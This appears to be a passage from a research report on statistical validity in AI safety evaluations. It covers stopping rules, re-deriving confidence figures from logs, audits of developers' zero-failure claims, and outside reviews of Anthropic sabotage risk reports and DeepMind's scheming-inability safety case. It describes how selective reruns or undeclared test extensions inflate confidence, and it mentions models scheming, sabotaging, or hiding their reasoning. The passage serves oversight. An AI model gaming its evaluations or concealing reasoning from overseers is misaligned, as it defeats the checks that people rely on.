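FDA has already accepted a prior based on earlier data. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, formally included results from a previous trial of the same product, and FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the new draft as permitting Bayesian methods but requiring sponsors to justify their priors and success criteria and evaluate the design in advance.

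International agreement is weaker. ICH labels the Bayesian section of E20 "not fully harmonized" and wants false positives controlled whichever statistical approach the sponsor chooses. Sponsors who borrow earlier data should also evaluate the new trial without it. The European Medicines Agency has published a concept paper that will shape its future guidelines, according to *EMA Seeks To Improve Regulatory Clarity On Bayesian Methods In Clinical Trials* (Slawther, 2026).

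FDA has also begun to question whether one error rate suits every drug. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary of a June draft, FDA may in some circumstances accept weaker statistical evidence than the 2.5% threshold requires. FDA also warns that 2.5% may not be strict enough when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

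The warning applies to the repaired plan. Suppose nine in ten submitted systems fail 0.2% of the time and the rest are exactly at the limit. Then 0.7% of the systems that pass are at the limit. If the proportions are reversed, 37% of the systems that pass are at the limit. The false-pass probability is 5% in both cases. Dropping the correction would raise the two shares to 1.1% and 47%, so the mix of submitted systems affects the share much more here than the correction does.

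### What the choice depends on for AI

The developer bears the delay and the extra trials when a good system fails a test, but users and the public bear most of the harm when a bad system passes. A developer choosing between versions for its own purposes can reasonably accept the uncorrected rule, since it bears the consequences of both kinds of error, but it is a poor judge of how much error other people should accept.

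Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how bad a false pass is compared with rejecting a good system. For every hundred systems whose failure rate is at the limit, the corrected plan prevents 2.6 false passes. For every hundred with a failure rate of 0.2%, it rejects 3.1 more than the uncorrected plan. If the two kinds of system are equally common, the correction is worthwhile, by a rough calculation that ignores the expense of trials, once a false pass is more than about 1.2 times as bad as rejecting a good system. If only one system in ten is at the limit, a false pass has to be about 11 times as bad. If the two kinds are equally common but the bad systems fail 2% of the time, it has to be about 16 times as bad, because the uncorrected plan already stops nearly all of them.

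These ratios are not very high for a release that could seriously harm people. A good system that is rejected can go through a longer test later, but a false pass may go unnoticed until it causes harm. For minor errors, such as badly formatted answers, the uncorrected rule may well be better.

The case for the posterior depends on whether anyone can defend a prior to people who don't share the developer's interests. The choice of prior greatly changes the number of trials needed. For the two populations in the last calculation, an evaluator who wants to be 95% sure that a system is one of the 0.2% systems needs 93 clean trials if nine in ten systems are of that kind, and 639 if only one in ten is.

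Test records from earlier systems are the obvious source for a prior, but using them to guide bets is safer. Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' answers to guide both the betting and the choice of questions, so misleading records can increase the number of trials needed but can't weaken the guarantee. A posterior whose prior comes from those records lacks this protection. An evaluator who doubts the records can therefore use them to set the bets and leave them out of the final probability.

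The choice of guarantee also depends on whether the evaluator is judging one system or many. For a single system with no comparable predecessors, the evaluator has little basis for estimating how common unsafe systems are, but the false-pass probability doesn't require that estimate. A regulator who reviews a hundred systems a year is responsible for the share of approved systems that are unsafe, and a 5% false-pass probability doesn't determine that share.

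A stream also supplies some of the missing evidence. Suppose a hundred systems each take the 299-trial test, and their average failure rate is 1%. If all of them are exactly at the limit, about 5 will have clean records, all of them false passes. If half fail 0.2% of the time and half fail 1.8%, about 28 will have clean records, and fewer than 1% of those passes will be false. A regulator can easily tell the two cases apart by the number of clean records, even though each system's own record is weak evidence of its failure rate. This only works if the regulator sees every result, including the failures.

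Evaluators who compare many systems may want a single guarantee for all of them. Khosravi and Huo provide one for leaderboards, using a betting score for each comparison between two models. The evaluator can drop a model at any time based on the observed results, and then freezes its scores. The guarantee still covers the ranks of all the models together, including those dropped early.

Records of earlier systems are least useful for assessing the new models that cause the most concern. If a model is much more capable than its predecessors or better at recognising tests, they are not a fair sample of what it might do. An evaluator can still use a prior based on earlier systems for routine updates and require the classical guarantee for models that depart from that pattern, provided that someone decides beforehand which releases count as routine.

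## Whether a valid figure can be recovered after the fact

A reviewer who receives a finished test report can no longer choose the plan or the bet. Nor can the reviewer tell from a printed record of one failure in 473 trials whether the right confidence figure is 95.0%, 92.4% or 88.8%. The reviewer has to recompute the figure from the protocol and the raw records, independently of whoever first reported it. This is called re-derivation, and whether it works depends mostly on how much of the record survives.

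### Re-derivation step by step

Suppose a developer reports one failure in 473 trials and claims 95% confidence. The reviewer can proceed as follows.

1. Obtain the written protocol, every run in time order, the excluded runs with the reason for each, all changes to the grader, and the model version behind each run.
2. Compare the log with the protocol. Run numbers should not skip, and the total should match an outside count such as the bill for computing. A long pause after trial 299 suggests that somebody looked at the results there.
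3. Rebuild the decision tree. For each point where testing could have stopped, write down which results would have led to a pass, a fail or more trials, including the branches that the evaluator never took.
4. Compute the probability that a system at the limit passes by each route, with the same recursion that a planner would use, and add the routes together.
5. Find the upper bound by raising the candidate failure rate until the observed result and all better ones have a combined probability of 5%. If the protocol doesn't say how to rank results, show the bound under each reasonable ranking.
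6. Simulate the whole protocol with separately written code.
7. Repeat the calculation under each doubtful assumption and report how far the answer moves.

The simulation in step 6 should draw trials one at a time and follow the wording of the protocol, so that it doesn't repeat a mistake in the decision tree. With 100,000 simulated tests, an estimate near 7.6% has a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a misread rule, such as the rule for whether the evaluator continues after two early failures in the three-stage plan.

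Step 7 usually matters more than the extra decimal places. Here is what it might look like if the protocol describes the two-stage extension plan but the log raises some questions:

| Assumption | Confidence that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| One fixed test of 473 trials, as the developer reported | 95.0% |
| Two stages, as the protocol describes | 92.4% |
| The evaluator would have run 155 more trials after a second failure | 90.7% |
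| A new grader, used from trial 300, misses one failure in five | 91.3% |
| The developer changed the model after the failure | 82.6% |
| An excluded run in the first stage was really a failure | None, because the system fails the plan |

Apart from an outright fail, the change of model weakens the result most. The 174 clean trials are then the only direct evidence about the version the developer wants to release, and a version at the limit would complete them without a failure 17.4% of the time. The upper bound rises to 1.71%. A reviewer who can get only one document besides the log should probably ask for the list of model versions.

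Exclusions need the most judgement. Dropping runs in which a tool crashed is harmless if crashes are unrelated to the model's behaviour, but a model that fails might also be more likely to crash the tool. It helps to know whether the person who excluded a run had already seen its score.

The log shows only the route that the evaluator took. Steps 3 to 5 also require the routes not taken, which is why the state of the record decides which method a reviewer can use:

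| State of the record | Method | Result for one failure in 473 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping rule is known | Exact calculation over all routes | 92.4% confidence under the extension plan, upper bound 1.13% |
| The rule is unknown, but the log contains every run | Sum of the errors of all possible stages, or a betting score | Roughly 80% to 90% confidence |
| Runs are missing | None | No valid figure |

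### A complete log without a stopping rule

Asking the evaluator about the rule afterwards may not help, because someone who passed a system after 473 trials may not know whether they would have gone on to 628.

The reviewer can still limit the damage by counting how many stages there could have been. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If an at-limit system passes each of $k$ stages with probability at most 5%, then

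$$P(\text{a false pass at any stage}) \le k \times 5\%$$

This holds however the stages are related, so it covers extensions, fresh tests and any mixture of the two. The reviewer can get an upper bound on the failure rate by dividing the 5% by $k$ and using the result in the single-stage formula.

| Possible stages | False-pass probability, extensions | False-pass probability, fresh tests | Crude ceiling | 95% upper bound for one failure in 473 |
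|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 9.8% | 10% | 1.17% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 14.3% | 15% | 1.27% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 18.5% | 20% | 1.34% |

The ceiling is close to the true value for fresh tests but almost twice the true value for four extensions. At twenty stages it reaches 100%, which is uninformative. For a few stages, though, anyone can compute it without software, and it can be used without knowing the details of the plan. For a two-stage plan, the crude bound is 1.17%, only slightly above the exact bound of 1.13%.

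Choosing $k$ is difficult because it has to count the stages that could have happened as well as those that did. If the evaluator picked the length of an extension after seeing the results, every length they might have picked counts as a separate stage. A reviewer who can't justify a small $k$ is better off with a betting score, which stays valid under any stopping rule.

The bet must still be one that nobody chose by looking at the results, which is hard to ensure when someone computes the score afterwards. For one failure in 473 trials, the most favourable bet in hindsight is the observed rate of 0.21%, which gives a score of 8.94. The 0.2% bet gives 8.93. So the 88.8% figure is legitimate if the 0.2% bet was already the reviewer's standard, but a reviewer who settles on 0.2% after reading the report has in effect picked the winner. Other bets give less:

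| Bet on a failure rate of | Score | Confidence that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 86.0% |
| 0.2% | 8.9 | 88.8% |
| 0.5% | 5.4 | 81.5% |
| Money spread evenly over all rates from 0% to 1% | 4.9 | 79.5% |

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to publish one standard bet and use it for every report, whatever the results. With the same record, the crude sum gives 90.0% confidence for two possible stages, 85.1% for three and 80.1% for four. The 0.2% bet therefore gives higher confidence than the crude sum when there are three or more possible stages, and the 0.5% bet does so when there are four or more.

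A reviewer who accepts the uniform prior can instead keep the posterior probability of 95.1%, since the stopping rule doesn't affect it, though others may dispute the choice of prior.

### Missing runs

Suppose one evaluator runs the 299-trial test once, while another repeats it until it comes out clean and then deletes the earlier attempts. If the system's failure rate is at the limit, the first evaluator gets a clean record about 5% of the time, and the second always gets one eventually. Their clean records are identical, so a formula that uses only the surviving record must return the same confidence for both evaluators, and the only valid confidence for the second is zero.

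No method can recover a valid figure without the deleted tests. The exact calculation would need the routes that ran through them, and the betting score would need their losses. Bayesian updating fails too, even though it can ignore the stopping rule. The second evaluator was certain to end up with a clean record at any failure rate short of 100%, so the record is no evidence about the rate. The posterior should therefore equal the prior, which under the uniform prior gives a 1% chance that the failure rate is below the limit instead of 95.1%.

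Partial information about the missing runs can help a little. If gaps in the numbering show how many runs are missing, the reviewer can count each one as a failure. But this makes a 1% limit much harder to meet. One missing run turns one failure in 473 trials into two in 474, and even the single-stage upper bound rises from just under 1% to 1.32%. Twenty missing runs raise it to about 6%. A record with one logged failure and one missing run would need 627 logged trials to pass as a fixed test.

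An outside limit on the total number of runs, such as a computing bill, only weakly constrains selective reporting. If an evaluator restarts the 299-trial test after every failure and keeps only the final attempt, a system with a true failure rate at the 1% limit has a 37% chance of producing a clean test within 1,000 runs and an 81% chance within 3,000. If the evaluator can delete single runs rather than whole tests, collecting 299 clean ones takes about 302 runs on average.

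### What developers have published

In tests for dangerous capabilities, success at a dangerous task counts against the model, and developers often want to report that there were no successes. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, audited such claims, looking for one from each of eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Singh gave priority to the earliest claim that reported a count with a result of zero or near zero.

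Three of the claims included a count. The last column of this table gives the result of the single-stage formula, calculated as if each unit were drawn independently from a wider population of similar units.

| Developer and model | Reported successes | What one unit is | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One attempt at a single task | 25.9% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | A task, scored over 30 attempts | 52.7% |
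| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | A challenge, scored over 5 to 30 attempts | 20.6% |

These percentages measure different things, and Singh warns against treating the task and attempt counts as independent trials. OpenAI's figure comes from repeated attempts at one task, so it can't be used to estimate how the model would do on others. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts at a challenge varies with its difficulty. Five failed attempts at a challenge are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt, and thirty with a rate of up to 9.5%. None of the three counts could support a limit of 1%, whichever unit is right.

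For Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, the selected claim had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for its Phi-4-Mini model. Without the count or the rounding rule, a reviewer can't tell whether that means, for example, no defects in 50 responses, with an upper bound of 5.8%, or four in 1,000 rounded down, with an upper bound of 0.91%. The second result is far stronger evidence of safety, even though it includes defects. The search found no qualifying document from the eighth developer, Mistral.

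The audit can't show how common such reporting is. Singh selected the claims partly because they reported zeros, and a developer who omits a denominator in one place may give it in another.

In a second re-analysis from 2026, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a test of whether the model's success rate is below a threshold, and work out how many trials the test needs. They apply the method to published evaluation data and conclude that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

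An underpowered test is too small to give a convincing result even when the capability is absent. At a 1% threshold and 95% confidence, that includes any test of fewer than 299 trials. A finding that the capability is absent may still be true, but the test hasn't established it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a version of Wald's sequential test, which they say needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They provide corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. If a developer makes ten separate claims of absence and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is false, an equal split leaves 0.5% for each. At a 1% threshold, every capability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. A single claim that all ten capabilities are absent doesn't need this correction, because the model has to pass all ten tests.

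Reviewers can check the size of a test from a published count if they know what the count refers to. To correct the result for testing in stages, they need the protocol and the log.

### A corrected time horizon

Recomputation has changed published figures for frontier AI models. One correction appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To estimate a model's time horizon, the evaluation organisation fits a curve to its success on about 230 tasks of different lengths:

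$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit should choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, the fit also included a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which made every curve a little too flat.

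For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. The mistake was in the shape of the curve and was unrelated to when testing stopped.

METR went on to ask which other choices might matter, and published an analysis much like step 7. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon at the time:

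| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | 11 h 59 min |
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Make both changes | 5 h 20 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |

Counterintuitively, better performance gives a shorter horizon in the last row. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% sooner.

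Most of the gap in the second row came from a handful of AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can move the result. Training on the public tasks might also explain it, but when METR asked, Anthropic said that the model had not trained on them. The adjustment for task lengths is even rougher. It adds artificial errors to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to lengths with no errors.

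These changes are larger than the correction, but METR finds that reasonable choices generally give results within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty.

Outsiders have recomputed some of this too. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analyses the public data with a Bayesian model. In the comments, a statistician who does some work with METR agrees with this approach to the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. But the public files have only one data point per task, and conclusions drawn from so little data depend heavily on the prior, a limitation acknowledged in the discussion. The internal analysis could estimate the errors in task lengths from tasks that several people had completed.

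None of these re-analyses corrects a frontier AI evaluation's published confidence figure for the test's stages.

### Checking printed numbers against each other

Psychologists have recomputed published statistics on a much larger scale. A program called statcheck extracts each test result that follows a standard format from an article, recalculates its P value, and compares it with the printed one. LSE's *statcheck* (2018), a blog post about the program, gives an example with a test statistic of 1.91 and 58 degrees of freedom. The article in the example reports a P value below 0.05, but the correct value is 0.06, so the result isn't significant by the usual standard.

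Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found about 258,000 results in 16,695 of them. Half of those 16,695 articles had at least one P value that didn't match its own test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. Most of the errors were small, and LSE considers them likely to be innocent copying mistakes. The serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, which could indicate a bias towards favourable errors.

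Statcheck allows for rounding. A printed test statistic of 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and the program reports an inconsistency only if no value in that range fits the printed P value. Compared with a manual check of 49 articles, it read about two-thirds of the results. It missed the rest mostly because it can't read tables or results in an unusual format.

Such an automatic check would be easy to build for AI evaluations, since a program can recompute an upper bound from the numbers of failures and trials. It would catch typing errors and misuse of the rule of three, but not an undeclared extension, because the bound recomputed from one failure in 473 trials would still match the reported 0.999%.

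It could even penalise careful evaluators. statcheck doesn't recognise P values corrected for multiple tests, and may flag them as errors. Nuijten and colleagues judged that this hardly affected their survey, because only 96 of the articles mentioned the Bonferroni correction. A program designed for single-stage tests would likewise reject the correct bound of 1.13% for the extension plan and accept the wrong one. To check the bound correctly, the program would need the stopping rule as well as the counts.

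### Drug regulators and raw data

Drug regulators come closer to fully re-deriving a figure, because they can hold the original protocol and the individual patient records as well as the published result. A company that wants to use a US trial to support a new drug application has to register it with the FDA before the trial starts. Turner (2004), a former FDA reviewer, explains in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* that the agency's reviewers often re-analyse the company's raw data using the methods in the original protocol. Turner (2005) adds in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* that they also check the protocol to make sure the company didn't form its hypothesis after seeing the results.

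One example is Paxil CR, a controlled-release antidepressant, as a treatment for panic disorder. According to a review article, three studies had demonstrated its efficacy, but the FDA's statistician found that only one was strongly positive. The second had a P value of 0.38 on the protocol's main analysis and 0.039 on a secondary analysis. The third was negative on both.

Registration also shows when studies are missing. A review of the literature on generalised anxiety listed one placebo-controlled trial of ordinary paroxetine (the version without controlled release), but the FDA's files contained three. The two unpublished trials were positive or marginally positive, so the missing evidence did not reverse the conclusion, but a reader of the journals could not have known that.

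The case most like an unplanned look at the data is a trial of the painkiller celecoxib. According to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, a prominent article reported less major bleeding with celecoxib than with alternative drugs, based on results at six months. The protocol had specified one year, and the regulators' analysis of the one-year results did not confirm the benefit. Someone who only recomputed the six-month figures would have found no error.

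Recomputation doesn't always make a product look worse. *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents* compared the two sources for rheumatoid arthritis drugs and found that they disagreed in 24 of 61 comparisons. The differences went one way in 15 cases and the other way in 9, and 11 were statistically significant.

European regulators started analysing raw data later. EMA (2022) said it based its assessments mainly on companies' summaries and study reports. It then began a pilot in which regulators analysed patient-level data themselves. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, EMA's interim report, covers five applications up to December 2023. In its survey, 83% of respondents saw added value in having the data from the start. They thought statistical re-analysis helped most with complex applications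 and with drugs whose balance of benefit and risk was in dispute. The survey measured respondents' opinions, not how many published figures changed.

Researchers without a regulator's powers have a much harder time getting the data they need. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* set out to repeat the analysis of 62 randomly chosen trials behind approved medicines, but the team obtained patient data for 10.

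## What recomputation adds to safety cases and outside audits

A recomputed confidence figure affects a release decision only through the argument that uses it. In a safety case, that argument starts from a top-level claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports those claims. Test results are usually near the bottom of this structure, so the importance of an error in them depends on how it affects the claims above.

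### From a test result to the top-level claim

Suppose a safety case requires 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, and a reviewer finds that the test gives only 92.4%. The difference is small, but the requirement is no longer met. Under Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, every claim above the doubtful one then counts as unsupported, including the top-level claim, until someone resolves the doubt (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*).

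A safety case may also use the upper bound in a further calculation. If people send a million harmful requests a year, a bound of 1% allows for up to 10,000 misses, and the corrected bound of 1.13% allows for up to 11,300. If a second filter with the same bound follows the first and the two fail independently, correcting both bounds raises the combined rate from 0.0100% to 0.0128%, so a 13% error in each bound becomes a 28% error in the combined rate.

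Third, the case may combine confidence figures directly by multiplying them. For five independent claims at 95%, the product is 77%. If all five tests had the unplanned extension and the correct figure for each is 92.4%, the product is 67%. It isn't clear what either product measures, so the drop may not be as serious as it looks.

### Why multiplying confidence levels is disputed

If five tests are independent and all five failure rates are exactly at their limits, multiplying the five confidence levels gives the chance that none of the tests produces a false pass. The product isn't the probability that all five claims are true, because a confidence level isn't the probability that a claim is true.

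A safety case often goes ahead only if all five tests pass. A false claim passes its own test at most 5% of the time, so the chance that a case containing a false claim goes ahead is also at most 5%.

The probability that all five claims are true depends on a prior. Suppose each failure rate is either 0.2% or exactly 1%, independently of the others. The table shows the result when 0.2% has a prior probability of nine in ten, and when it has one in ten:

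| Question about five tests that all passed | Single-stage tests (299 clean trials) | Tests with the unplanned extension |
|---|---|---|
| How often would a case with a false claim get this far, at most? | 5% | 7.6% |
| How often would five systems at the limit produce no false pass? | 77% | 67% |
| How probable is it that all five claims are true, if nine in ten such claims are? | 95% | 95% |
| How probable is it, if one in ten such claims is true? | 5% | 4% |

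The prior moves the answer from 95% to 5%, while the extension hardly changes it. The 77% figure could therefore be far too low or far too high as a probability that the whole argument holds.

The product matters when a safety case needs several bounds to hold at once, for example because it adds up the harm from five sources. For 95% confidence in all five bounds at once, each test needs 459 clean trials instead of 299 if the error is split equally.

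### Putting numbers on a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. They use "confidence" to mean a degree of belief, so multiplying confidences makes sense for them in a way that it doesn't for test results. They compare confidence to the 95% trust someone might place in a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20, which is separate from the forecast of sun itself.

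The chosen part of the safety case is the claim that if AI enables a new type of attack, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and they shut the system down within one more day. Each of these three claims needs a supporting assumption, for instance about where the evidence came from, and so does the step that combines them, which makes seven components in total.

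To show the method, Barrett and colleagues assigned made-up probabilities of 0.6 to 0.9 to the components and combined them in two ways:

- Multiplying all seven gives 0.17.
- Adding up the doubts gives a floor. If component $i$ has probability $p_i$, the overall probability is at least $1 - \sum_i (1-p_i)$. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the floor is below zero and they report it as zero.

Working backwards, they found that 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in each of the seven components under either method. They expect this to be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

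Only the multiplication requires the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. The floor holds however the claims are related. Independence is doubtful here because the same staff and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. If one team's good work makes all three claims more likely to hold together, multiplying understates the probability that they all hold.

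Both methods also give lower confidence to more thorough safety cases. Seven components at 99% each multiply to 93%, and fourteen multiply to 87%, even if the longer list only makes existing doubts explicit. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow manual adjustments for this. They advise caution with absolute probabilities and would use them mainly for less critical systems.

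Correcting for a stopping rule is a modest improvement. Replacing 95% with 92.4% for one component lowers the product by less than 3%. In the same illustration, resolving one doubt about whether monitoring would notice a new attack raises the product from 0.17 to 0.25. Most of the seven components also concern what people would do in an emergency, which more test prompts cannot settle.

To keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer who wants to argue for a particular failure rate should state it inside the case as a claim with its own justification. A recomputed bound belongs there. Doubts about whether the test resembles real attacks then remain visible separately.

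### What METR checked at Anthropic

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments in detail. The first concerned sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The reviewers saw an unredacted report, an internal critique and written answers to their questions, but they do not describe recomputing any reported statistic.

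METR had to take several things on trust. It asked Anthropic how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4, but could not directly verify the estimates. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment relied on. METR wanted to check the answers in private interviews with employees, but had completed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

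Anthropic first reported that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for more details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The second and third reviews both deal with a survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) points out that this overstates the result. Three people had first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five, and METR understood that all of them had changed their answers.

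By May, METR had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) describes the error as counting a missing response as a negative one. This correction is the closest any of the three reviews comes to re-deriving a figure, but METR learned of the error from Anthropic's correspondence and had only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

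A reviewer could calculate bounds for this survey by treating the staff as a random sample:

| Treatment of the answers | Staff who think the model could do it | 95% upper bound on that share |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leave out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Count the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Use the first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |

The follow-up matters far more than the missing answer. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, so the count of such answers could fall but not rise, as if an evaluator had retested only the failures. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed these employees hard, but couldn't rule out that they felt some pressure.

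Even the correct bound would be weak evidence about the model, because it describes the share of staff who hold a particular opinion. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance of a replacement and one who saw none would have chosen the same answer. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, a larger sample and more neutral wording. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

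### The review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review with much less contact with the developer. Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

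DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In its view, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these. The reviewers doubted that a model would need both, noting that in 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes without anyone hiding anything.

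The reviewers also questioned how much evidence the tests provide. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. If a model failed every test, the upper bound on its success rate would be 24% with eleven independent tests and 63% with three.

The reviewers did not make that calculation themselves. They considered scoring the strength of the evidence numerically but decided against reporting point estimates, because the inputs would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead. They judged that the stealth tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini lacked the skill on those tasks, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the skill in real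 use.

| Review | Statistics recomputed | What the reviewers had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | None reported | Estimates of training compute, and most of the checklist answers |
| METR, March 2026 | None reported, but METR compared the survey claim with the published first answers | Private explanations that led METR to drop or downgrade some concerns |
| METR, May 2026 | One survey count corrected from correspondence, with no recount of raw responses | Summaries of the follow-up conversations |
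| Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026 | None reported | The published test scores and an incomplete description of the deployment |

This is partly because the reviewers were judging whether whole arguments held together, and little of the evidence came with a confidence level they could have recomputed. But their work also shows how rarely an outside reviewer traces a published number back to the records behind it.

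### How independent the reviewers are

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about Anthropic's training, and the May review had no redactions. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only. METR (2026) also published two versions of its March review, one of the report as first received and one of the revised report, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic's changes resolved.

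Auditors can also depend on a developer for money and tools. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on state Senator Jerry McNerney's website, describes METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and analysed the records with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

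None of this shows that METR's conclusions were wrong, and a reviewer with no access would have learned much less. But it strengthens the case for recomputation, because readers who rely on METR's judgement also have to consider how free METR was to criticise the developer. If a second reviewer can reproduce a figure from the same log, readers can rely much less on whoever calculated it first, although both reviewers still depend on the developer for a complete log.

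### What laws and standards ask for

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law makes Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

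The auditor's task is to check compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the duties, which include publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and updating it every year. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. Whether an auditor will recompute anything therefore probably depends on what the developer has promised. The auditor has a figure to check if the framework commits to "95% confidence under a written stopping rule" rather than only to "rigorous evaluation".

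California chose a voluntary system, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in September 2026. Under SB 813, independent verification organisations with appropriate expertise will assess AI systems, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The state has until January 2028 to certify these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Readers cannot learn from the register or a certificate whether an auditor has seen the raw records of a particular test.

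The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers set their acceptance criteria in advance and calls for independent outside evaluations in many cases. Providers also give the EU's AI Office a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. These samples help an official judge whether a test is sensible, but five transcripts aren't enough to recompute a failure rate.

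NIST, the US standards agency, has published voluntary guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations. The guidance separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This distinction is why the optstop intervals were too narrow for general claims.

### Whether to require recomputation

The strongest practical argument for requiring recomputation is that it takes little work. A reviewer who has the protocol and a complete log can do the main calculation in minutes, though comparing the two documents may take days, whereas the DeepMind review took about four person-months. Disagreements about the calculation are also easier to settle than disagreements about whether a test measures stealth, which experts may never resolve. If two experts calculate confidence levels of 95.0% and 92.4%, they can trace the difference to the rule for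 extending the test.

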